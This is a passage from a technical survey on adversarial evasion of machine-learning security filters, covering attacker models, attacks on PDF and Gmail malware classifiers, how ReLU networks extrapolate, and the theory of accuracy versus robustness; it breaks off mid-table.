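None of these theorems is much use for analysing an attacker who doesn't care how much they have to change. In the ten-feature cube from the earlier sections, an attacker who starts at the malicious centre must make ten times as much total change, summed across the features, to evade the sum-above-5 rule as to evade the one-feature rule, yet random guesses get past both equally often.

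This fits what Sethi and colleagues found when they compared a linear SVM that favours few features with an ensemble that spreads its decisions over many: effective attack rates differed by only about 0.01. But nearly every attack succeeded against both, which left little room for a difference to appear. The ensemble's members also had the same penalty as the single SVM, so the study didn't compare a narrow margin with a wide one. Nor did it measure how far an attacker would have to alter a given malicious input, so the result is compatible with everything that Demontis and colleagues found about regularisation.

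The best defence can even reverse with the type of attacker. Sethi and colleagues cite a result by Vorobeychik and Li on defenders who can pick a classifier at random for each input. The defender should pick all the classifiers equally often against a minimal-change attacker, but shouldn't randomise at all against a free-search attacker.

### Accepted points that are not attacks

The high success rates of free search depend on counting every accepted list of numbers as a successful attack. Sethi and colleagues didn't turn these lists back into emails or network connections.

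For Spambase, many of the lists can't correspond to any email. Most of its features are percentages, such as the share of an email's words that are "free" or "credit". The percentages for different words can't add up to more than 100, but the simulated attacker draws each one independently. In a random point, each percentage is on average about half its highest value in the dataset, and their total is well over 100%. Most of the accepted points that start the attack are therefore impossible emails, and most of the attacks built from them probably are too.

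Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own theorems, which assume the attacker can probe any point in the feature space. A real attacker has to submit real objects, so using an accepted point means producing an email or file with those features, which Nelson and colleagues call "a generally difficult task".

The object must also still do what the attacker wants. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, discuss both requirements for malicious PDF files. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker who adds one can't also reduce the file size without changing something else. They also show that distance in feature space is a poor guide to whether an attack still works. Inserting many instructions that do nothing may move the file a long way without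 harming the attack, while removing one JavaScript tag is a tiny change that may disable the malicious code.

### Attacks on working files

Tong and colleagues tested whether a defence designed for changes to feature vectors also works against changes to real files. They used four PDF classifiers. Two, SL2013 and Hidost, use a PDF's structure, meaning which objects it contains and how these refer to one another. The other two are versions of PDFRate and use content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size.

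The real attack was EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It keeps the most promising variants and alters them again. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that the file is still malicious. EvadeML receives the classifier's score for every variant, whereas most attackers get only an accept or reject answer.

Tong and colleagues hardened classifiers by repeatedly attacking them and retraining them with the successful evasions added to the training data. They did this once with EvadeML and once with attacks that changed the feature values directly, then tested the hardened classifiers against EvadeML. Retraining on the files EvadeML produced worked for all four classifiers, but retraining on altered feature vectors adequately protected only the two content-based classifiers, not the two structure-based ones.

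The earlier training had not accounted for what Tong and colleagues call conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. Standard statistical methods don't identify these features, so the team wrote an algorithm that does. When they repeated the training without letting the simulated attacker alter the conserved features, the structure-based classifiers became robust to EvadeML as well.

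Results from Tong and colleagues also partly support working with feature vectors. Classifiers hardened with EvadeML were fragile against other attacks on real files. Those hardened with feature-space attacks held up well against all of them, even attacks that altered the conserved features. Training against a simplified attacker can prepare a filter for a wider range of real ones, provided the simplification keeps the most important constraint.

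Fixed features can greatly shrink the part of the accepted region that the attacker can use. Suppose some of the features in the ten-feature cube are stuck at 0.25, the typical malicious value, and the attacker picks the rest at random. The table shows the chance that each of three filters accepts the result. For the filter that uses one feature, the figure is an average over the possible choices of stuck features.

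| Features stuck at 0.25 | One feature above 0.5 | Sum above 5 | Sum above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 35% | 17% | 1% |
| 5 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.0008% |
| 7 | 15% | 0 | 0 |

When some features are stuck, the sum-above-5 rule is safer than the one-feature rule, because each stuck feature keeps the sum low and the others have to make up for it. Spreading the weights can therefore help even against free search. A boundary closer to the legitimate data helps even more, and the attacker cannot enter the box between 0.6 and 0.9 if even one feature is stuck.

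However, real malware can leave the attacker a good deal of freedom. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked the system that scans Gmail attachments. The system first compares a file with known malware signatures. A neural network called Magika then identifies the file type, and the file goes to a scanner for that type. The researchers attacked Magika rather than the specialised scanners. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF scanner never examines the file.

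Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Changing just 13 bytes fooled it in 90% of cases. The researchers also worked with Google engineers to show that altered malware could get through Gmail's whole system, sending the files only to themselves. They had an unusual advantage because Gmail used the same version of Magika that Google had published, so they could calculate which bytes to change.

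Nasr and colleagues argue that the number of changed bytes isn't a natural measure of how hard it is for an attacker to modify malware. People will notice if an attacker alters a photograph too much, but nobody has to look at a malicious file for it to work. Malware writers already compress, encrypt and rewrite their code to produce endless variants, and changing every byte of a comment in a web page doesn't affect how the page looks. As long as the file still works, changing 1,000 bytes may be no harder for the attacker than changing 10.

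But Nasr and colleagues' attacker doesn't have the complete freedom of the attacker in Anchor Points either. They assume that someone first writes the malware and then alters it to avoid detection, since the two jobs need different skills. The attacker has to preserve the malicious function but can change much of what surrounds it.

Hardening Magika still helped. Even an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against the improved version, which Google now uses in Gmail. The improvement can't all be credited to greater distance from the boundary, because Nasr and colleagues also let the defender keep some information secret in these tests.

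### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. Criminals appear to use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and academia, looked for real attackers who compute gradients, which show how to change an input to lower its score fastest. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Nasr and colleagues write, slightly more cautiously, that very few such attacks on production systems are known.

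The usual explanation is that criminals have easier options. Nasr and colleagues write, for example, that someone who wants to fool an image classifier can try pictures until one works, or change the brightness. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense* argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no access to its outputs. Outsiders generally can't query an intrusion detector, and its features constrain one another so tightly that many calculated changes would be impossible to carry out.

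This evidence counts against the assumptions on both sides. Demontis and colleagues measured the benefits of regularisation against an attacker who knows the whole model, which few real attackers do. But the Anchor Points attack needs 1,000 answers from the filter, which an attacker making blind changes doesn't collect. In the phishing-page study from the first section, the attackers cropped, masked and blurred images. The altered pages still had to fool their victims, so these attackers resemble minimal-change attackers more than free-search ones, although they probably didn't try to find the smallest change.

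Such studies may underrepresent skilled attackers. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would exclude any page the detector confidently accepted. The Gmail experiment also shows that calculation is sometimes easier, since changing 13 bytes took less work than disguising the malware from a specialised scanner.

### Fraud, phishing, spam and malware

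Payment fraud fits the minimal-change model best. For the card thief from the first section, the distance to the boundary is partly measured in money. A filter that accepts only modest spending also limits the damage when the thief gets past it. Probing the filter is risky too, because a suspicious purchase can get the card blocked.

A phishing page has to look like the website it imitates, so the attacker can't change its appearance much. But the attacker can rewrite the code behind the page in any way that produces the same picture. A filter that examines the picture mainly faces minimal-change attacks, so a wide margin is useful. For a filter that examines the code, the size of the accepted region matters more.

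Spam is in between. The advertisement must still sell something, so spammers can't freely remove or misspell words. But Lowd and Meek note that spammers also add unrelated words, sentences and even paragraphs typical of legitimate email. This takes little effort, so a large distance offers little protection if enough innocent text can outweigh the sales pitch. The Hotmail experiment penalised adding a word as much as obfuscating one, which probably overstates how hard evasion is for a real spammer. Spammers who face blacklists also benefit from a large accepted region.

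In the most realistic model for malware, the attacker can search over any changes that preserve the malicious function. Distance measured over all the features, or over all the bytes of a file, means little when the attacker can change most of them freely. Distance over the features that the attacker can't change is much more useful, and a filter that relies on those features leaves the attacker less of its accepted region to use.

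Automated programs that pretend to be human users come closest to pure free search. A fake mouse movement doesn't have to deliver an advertisement or run malicious code, so any movement that the filter accepts will do. Sethi and Kantardzic's free-search results are therefore most believable for CAPTCHA, the dataset of mouse movements, out of the three security datasets they attacked. Even there, the program has to produce an actual path across the screen, and it can't choose the path's length, duration and average speed independently.

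## How neural networks label inputs far from their training data

Most of the experiments described so far used linear models, decision trees or small datasets. Many newer filters, such as Magika, are neural networks. A neural network can have a boundary of almost any shape, so in principle it could enclose the legitimate data and reject everything else. But ordinary training doesn't require this, and far from the data the most common kind of network behaves much like a linear model.

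### Flat pieces that never end

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum z of the values it receives. The most common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), so it is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs z unchanged. While the same neurons stay on, the network is a linear function of its input. N neurons have at most 2ᴺ patterns of on and off, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and its score is linear in each. Some of these regions must extend to infinity, because a finite number of bounded regions can't fill an infinite space.

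For example, take a tiny network that judges emails only by the number of links, n:

score = −1 + 2 × max(0, n − 1) − 3 × max(0, n − 2)

The filter accepts a message with one link (score −1) and rejects a message with two (score 1). Beyond two links, both neurons are on and the score is 3 − n, so the filter accepts every message with more than three links. If the network turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, it gives a message with one link a 73% probability of being legitimate and a message with ten links a 99.9% probability. If the training data contained only messages with one or two links, a network whose score keeps rising with the number of links could have fitted them equally well.

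*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence grows as an input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it along a straight path through the network's linear regions. The regions are convex, so the path can't leave one and come back. There are also finitely many, so the path must eventually enter a last region and stay there. In that region every class's score changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the fastest-growing class over the others increases without limit and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in any region, which is very likely to hold for a normally trained network.

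The theorem doesn't determine which label the network becomes certain of, so a filter could also become certain that a distant input is malicious. But an attacker can choose the direction in which to move the input. Repeatedly adding the keyword "/Linearized", as one attacker did to evade a linear PDF filter, moves the file along a straight path of this kind. Far enough along such a path, each extra copy also changes a ReLU network's score by a fixed amount, and if that change favours "legitimate", enough copies will get the file accepted.

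An image can only move a limited distance from the training data, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit matters by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers moved those values back into the range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

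A different kind of model avoids this. A radial basis function network gives class k the score

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the xₗ are training points, αₖₗ is the weight of point l for class k, and γ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Far from all the training points every score is close to zero, so the model divides its confidence equally among the classes. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. With two classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by a total of 10 between the classes, the confidence in each class is between 49% and 51% at any distance of at least 2.5 from the training data. A filter could treat such a score as a reason for abstention, which means declining to classify the input. If it has to accept or reject, it will still label all of this space, however low its confidence.

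The theorem about ReLU networks also fails for some modern designs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) analyses networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, normally use this operation or a similar one. Using neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks, the paper proves that a single such operation keeps the output bounded however far the input is from the training data. The network can still be confident, though, because a bounded score can still be high. A two-class score of 7, for instance, corresponds to 99.9% confidence.

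### Unfamiliar inputs in practice

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on changes more common in practice than scaled-up noise, such as noisy images or sketches instead of photographs. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions usually moved towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was often close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each label in the training data.

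One explanation for how neural networks label unfamiliar inputs is that their later layers respond to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so the signal it produces shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on constants stored in the network, which reflect the average training label.

If a filter reverts to the label frequencies in its training data for unfamiliar messages, the mix of training labels could determine how large its blind spots are. If 90% of the training messages were legitimate, the filter would give an unfamiliar message a 90% chance of being legitimate and accept it. If most were malicious, it would reject the message.

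Kang and colleagues also showed how to make the constant output cautious. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average reward of −3.5, so a network that reverts to predicting the average rewards abstains. Their reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the inputs became less like the training data, while standard classifiers almost never abstained.

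These findings are compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of limited length, which excludes inputs scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues' experiments also show lower confidence on many unfamiliar images. Their digit network averaged 99% confidence on digits and 46% on noise. A network trained to recognise animals and vehicles showed a much smaller drop, from 95% on images of that kind to 80% on photographs of house numbers.

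But an attacker can choose which unfamiliar input to send. Hein and colleagues altered the noise images to raise the digit network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Confidence rose from 46% to 100%, though the images still looked nothing like digits. Kang and colleagues also list adversarial inputs among the exceptions to the pattern they describe. A tendency towards caution on ordinary unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a filter will resist an attacker who can search freely for inputs that fool it.

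### Directions in which the data never vary

An input can be unlike all the training data without being far from them. Suppose a filter uses a feature x, which is typically 0.75 for legitimate files and 0.25 for malicious ones, and a feature z, which is 0 in every training file. The rules "accept if x is above 0.5" and "accept if x + 10z is above 0.5" give the same label to every training file and to every test file with z = 0. But a typical malicious file is 0.25 from the first boundary and only 0.025 from the second, because a tiny increase in z is enough to get the file accepted under the second rule.

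Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use the term boundary tilting for turning a classifier's boundary so that it lies closer to the data but few or no labels change. This is possible even if the data vary slightly in the direction towards which the boundary turns. In their example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Turning the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data, but shrinks the distance to the boundary by a factor of about six for nearly all the rest.

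An SVM gives z no weight, since doing so would increase the penalty ½‖w‖² without reducing any errors. But to fit difficult training points, it can tilt towards a direction with a little variance. Tanay and Griffin demonstrated this with images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. A linear SVM learned to use only the right half, and fooling it required visibly changing the shade of that half.

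They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can label reliably. A soft-margin SVM's boundary hardly changed. A strict SVM had to fit every noise image, and its boundary turned 97% of a right angle away from the one halfway between the two class averages. It made no training errors, but barely visible changes to an image could now alter its label. Wu and Yu found the same conflict between minimum and average margin.

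Regularisation prevented most of the tilting, but only when the SVM worked on the original pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance, a common step called whitening, an SVM misclassified only 1.5% of test images of threes and sevens, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter its labels. The rescaling had greatly magnified directions with almost no variance, some of it due to rounding errors, so the SVM could use them with very little regularisation penalty.

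A neural network's score can depend on directions in which the training data has no variance, because the network's weights start at random values. If a feature z is 0 in every training file, training never changes the weights that connect z to the first layer. They keep their random starting values, so z affects the score as soon as an attacker makes it nonzero.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) turned this into a theorem. It assumes that the training data lie in a flat subspace, which leaves some directions unused, and that training changes only the first layer of a two-layer network. If there are enough unused directions, the same direction of change can flip the label of any input in the subspace, when applied forwards for one class and backwards for the other. The required change is small compared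 with the input, at least for the inputs with the weakest scores. The proof needs many unused directions, roughly 4,000 for a network with ten neurons and 10,000 input features, but the researchers regard this as a limitation of their method.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. Adding unused input dimensions makes the network more vulnerable to changes in those dimensions but doesn't affect its accuracy on new data from the same source, so a test set from that source wouldn't reveal the vulnerability.

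Melamed and colleagues suggest starting with smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training so that the unused weights shrink a little at every step. They tried smaller starting weights on a three-layer network trained on digits that they had reduced to 32 of 784 dimensions. Attackers then needed larger changes to fool the network, but the smaller starting weights made almost no difference when attackers had to stay within those 32 dimensions.

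Real data rarely lie exactly in a flat subspace. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% of the variance, and the data still vary a little along the rest. Melamed and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open problem.

An attacker who has to submit real files can move an input in only some of the directions that the training data leave unused. For example, if a PDF filter counts a rare type of object that happened not to occur in the training files, the attacker may be able to add one to a PDF.

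### What training prefers

Small changes can also fool a network in directions that do vary. Many different networks can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to find some of them rather than others. Researchers call this its implicit bias. For ReLU networks without skip connections or similar complications, earlier work had shown that once a network labels all the training data correctly, continued training moves its weights towards a solution of

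minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i

where θ contains all the weights and N(x) is the network's score. More exactly, the weights approach a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a solution, which may not be the best one. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

This looks like a hard-margin SVM, but it makes the scores large relative to the size of the weights. In a linear model without a constant term, that is the same as maximising the distance to the boundary. A network with several layers, however, can have large scores relative to its weights and still have a boundary close to its training data.

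Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that this can happen in a two-layer ReLU network of any width. An earlier paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), had shown it for the training points themselves when these are almost at right angles to one another. Frei and colleagues extended the result to new inputs and much larger training sets. They assume that

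- the data form k clusters in d dimensions, and every input in a cluster has the same label;
- the centres of the clusters have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another;
- k is not too large compared with d, and each label belongs to a substantial share of the clusters;
- the training data contain at least about k ln²(d) examples, enough to cover every cluster.

When d is large, the trained network almost always labels new inputs correctly, but a change of about √(d/k) flips most of its labels. Another network of the same kind is just as accurate but withstands changes of up to about √d.

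An example with d = 10,000 and k = 100 shows where the difference comes from. Every centre has length 100, and half of them belong to each class. The example ignores the spread within clusters and assumes that the centres are exactly at right angles. A linear rule can add up the directions of all 100 centres, with a plus or minus sign for the class, and score every centre 1 or −1. But its score responds to changes in all 100 directions, so a change of length 10 can bring it to zero. The robust network has one neuron for each cluster, which stays off for inputs from the other clusters. Near any centre its score depends on a single direction, and no change smaller than 50 brings it to zero. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained network, although it isn't linear, is sensitive to all the directions in the same way as the linear rule.

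Their result weakens the idea, suggested by Xu and colleagues' work on SVMs, that generalisation and resistance to small changes go together. The trained network correctly labels the inputs in a cluster even when they are scattered at random by a distance of about √d. This tolerance of random variation is enough for generalisation but not for security, because a much smaller change in the worst direction makes the network mislabel an input.

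Frei and colleagues point out that when data form tightly packed clusters, copying the label of the nearest training point would withstand changes of about √d. However, the similar k-nearest neighbours method accepted nearly all of Sethi and Kantardzic's Anchor Points attacks, so withstanding small changes doesn't by itself stop an attacker who can search freely for inputs the classifier accepts.

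### When the same bias helps

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the weakness arises because each ReLU neuron, when trained on clustered data, tends to learn the average direction of a whole class instead of the direction of one cluster. To encourage neurons to specialise, they propose a "polynomial ReLU", which multiplies a neuron's output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With 50 clusters in a class, the cosine between one cluster's centre and the class average is about 0.14. If the power is 2, then for an input at that centre, a neuron that has learned the average keeps only 2% of its ordinary output, while one that matches the cluster exactly keeps all of it.

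Min and Vidal proved that, for inputs of length 1 in k clusters, a classifier built from class averages fails when an input changes by about 1/√k, while one built from specialised neurons withstands changes of up to about 0.71. Their experiments supported their 2024 conjecture that training would find these two classifiers, but they had not proved it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the part of the conjecture about ordinary ReLU networks, for clusters exactly at right angles to each other and small starting weights. They also found a remedy that keeps the ordinary neurons, which is to label each training example with its cluster and not just its class. A two-layer network then learns the separate clusters and becomes as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on real images.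 For malware, the equivalent would be to label each file with its family instead of just "malicious".

Even when training favours a robust boundary, it may take too long to reach one. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two neurons and just two training points, at −1 and 1. The boundary with the widest margin is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it. But after t steps the remaining distance is generally proportional to 1/ln(t), so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. If the distance is 0.1 after a thousand steps, it will be about 0.05 after a million and 0.025 after a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues also report that Min and Vidal have since proved that gradient flow finds robust solutions with the polynomial ReLU, but that proof gives no upper bound on training time.

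### Larger models and more data

More data can correct some of these problems, but only where the new examples fall. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes small ReLU networks that learned the curve x² from points between −3 and 3. More points helped the networks place their linear pieces better inside this range. Outside it, a ReLU network extends its last piece in a straight line. A network that matched the curve's height and slope at 3 would predict 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

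*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a similar failure in a network trained on handwritten digits. The network classified printed digits poorly, even those that resembled its training data, and did worse on less similar ones.

The theorems still apply to larger networks of the same kind, since the result of Hein and colleagues holds for ReLU networks of any finite size and that of Frei and colleagues holds for any width. But large models trained on broad collections of data differ in other ways. Many use layer normalisation, and far more inputs are close to their training data.

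*OODBench* (2026) tested large vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on images unlike their usual data. Every model did significantly worse on the harder of these images than on familiar ones. Since the benchmark used a scoring model to select unfamiliar images, part of the drop may come from the selection. The result shows that current large models still have trouble with unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show whether scale or broader training has reduced the problem. It is also only weak evidence about evasion, because nobody had designed the images to fool the models.

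## Whether accuracy and robustness conflict in principle

A neural network can label ordinary new inputs correctly and still fail when an attacker changes them slightly. Perhaps no classifier could do well on both kinds of input, and the defender has to choose. Such a classifier may instead exist but take more training data to find than the defender has. It is also possible that the data are sufficient and the training method is inadequate.

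Separating three quantities helps distinguish these cases: standard accuracy (on new, unaltered inputs), robust accuracy (under a limited attack), and the number of training examples needed to reach a given level of either.

Theory doesn't show that standard and robust accuracy must always conflict. They conflict, roughly, when the attacker can change the most informative features by more than those features differ between the two classes. This applies only to attackers who can change an input by a limited amount, so it doesn't cover those who can search freely.

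### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. In a spam filter, the first feature might be whether the recipient has ever written to the sender, and the others the frequencies of thousands of words that are slightly more common in legitimate mail.

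Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.04. Each weak feature alone predicts the label with 51.6% accuracy. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it is more than four standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.997% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature.

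If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.08, they can subtract 0.08 from each weak feature when the true label is +1, which moves the mean of the average from 0.04 to −0.04. The accuracy of the averaging classifier then falls from 99.997% to 0.003%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because that feature is always +1 or −1 and a change of 0.08 can't flip its sign.

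No way of combining the two kinds of feature avoids this conflict. Suppose a classifier has a standard accuracy of 99%. The reliable feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features instead on at least four fifths of that 5%. On the other 95% of inputs, the attacker can change the weak features so that an input whose reliable feature is right looks just like an input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 20% of the 95% right, or 19% of all inputs.

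In general, Tsipras and colleagues proved that

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error rate

With p = 95%, the robust accuracy is at most 19 times the standard error rate:

| Standard accuracy | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible robust accuracy | 95% | 76% | 57% | 38% | 19% | 1.9% |

The limit applies to every classifier, however flexible, even one designed with full knowledge of the distribution, so more training data can't raise it.

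Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a soft-margin SVM trained on unlimited data has a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% on this task. If the training objective includes the attack, both are 95%. The SVM's wide margin does not protect it here because an SVM measures its margin as a straight-line distance, while this attacker has a separate limit for each feature. The straight-line distance from a typical input to the boundary is 4 for the averaging classifier (0.04 × √10,000) and only 1 for the classifier that uses the reliable feature. If an attacker could move inputs a straight-line distance of 2, the averaging classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time, and the other would always fail. Whether accuracy and robustness conflict therefore depends on the attacker as well as the data.

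### Useful features that are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claimed that real images also contain many features that are informative but fragile. They define a feature as any function f(x) of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if this average stays positive when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. In the example above, the attack lowers this average from 0.04 to −0.04 for a weak feature, but only from 0.90 to 0.82 for the reliable feature.

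They tested the claim on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like the original with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the normal data and about 10% for guessing.

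In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues chose each new label according to the old one, relabelling every dog as a cat, for example. Any network that learned the features people see would then do badly on the test images. The network still got 43.7% of them right, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

They also did the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had good standard accuracy and considerable robust accuracy. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the classifier had almost no robustness.

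Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries were vulnerable in directions that hardly helped to tell the classes apart, so a defender could straighten them with little loss of accuracy. Giving up a fragile but informative feature, however, can reduce accuracy. The same classifier can have a tilted boundary and rely on fragile features, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features don't explain every successful attack. They also describe a task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and not robust. The existence of fragile features therefore doesn't prove that a conflict is unavoidable.

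### When the classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that accuracy and robustness should not conflict for real images. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An input that an attacker moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier is always right, with or without the attack.

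They measured these distances in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument works if the closest two images from different classes are more than twice the attack limit apart.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Twice the limit | Closest pair, both training images | Closest pair, test and training image |
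|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every dataset passed after the researchers removed a few duplicate or very noisy images. They concluded that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on such data, and that the task of Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic because its classes overlap.

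They think the failure comes from learning. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. Its standard accuracy was 83.5%, versus 93.8% for an ordinary network. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the problem. On the house numbers, it raised one robust training method's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

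But distances between the images in a dataset can't show that the classes themselves are far apart. A dataset drawn from the overlapping task of Tsipras and colleagues would easily pass the same test, because two inputs with 10,000 noisy features will almost certainly differ a lot in at least one of them. Even among 50,000 examples, every pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, which is 50 times the attack limit of 0.08. Yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust on that task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the underlying distribution and that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results on new data.

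The classifier in their proof also depends on every possible member of each class, not just the training examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows how much this can matter, using a family of tasks in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists but no learning program achieves an average robust accuracy of 51% or more. A learning program can easily find a linear rule with 100% standard accuracy, because the label always equals the sign of one feature. The label also depends on the signs of some robust features, but in a way that differs from task to task. With 100 such features there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs, and training data would cover almost none of them.

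The separation argument has a more basic problem for security filters. An attacker who can rewrite most of an email or file may be able to change it by more than half the distance between the classes, and data nullification removes that distance. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that tidy benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the classes are separate. They compared the boundaries of the most accurate and most robust classifiers, allowing boundaries of any shape. The distance between the two is at most proportional to the attack limit ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. Making the attack 100 times weaker reduces this upper bound by a factor of 100 in the smooth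 case and 10 in the case with corners. They proved that these rates are the best possible, or nearly so, but the rates describe how far the boundary moves, not how many inputs change label.

Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, although it holds for all classifiers. The two results are compatible because the constant of proportionality depends on the data, and a limit of 0.08 isn't small when the classes differ by only 0.08 in each weak feature. The version for finite training data requires between about ε^(−1.5d) and ε^(−3d) examples for d features, which is at least 10¹⁵ with ten features and ε = 0.1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't show this.

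### How much data robustness takes

Learning a classifier that withstands attacks may take more data than learning one that is accurate without them, even if the same classifier is best in both cases. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two bell-shaped clusters of data, one for each class.

Suppose each of 10,000 features averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, or the reverse, with a standard deviation of 5. The learning program reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5.

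| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
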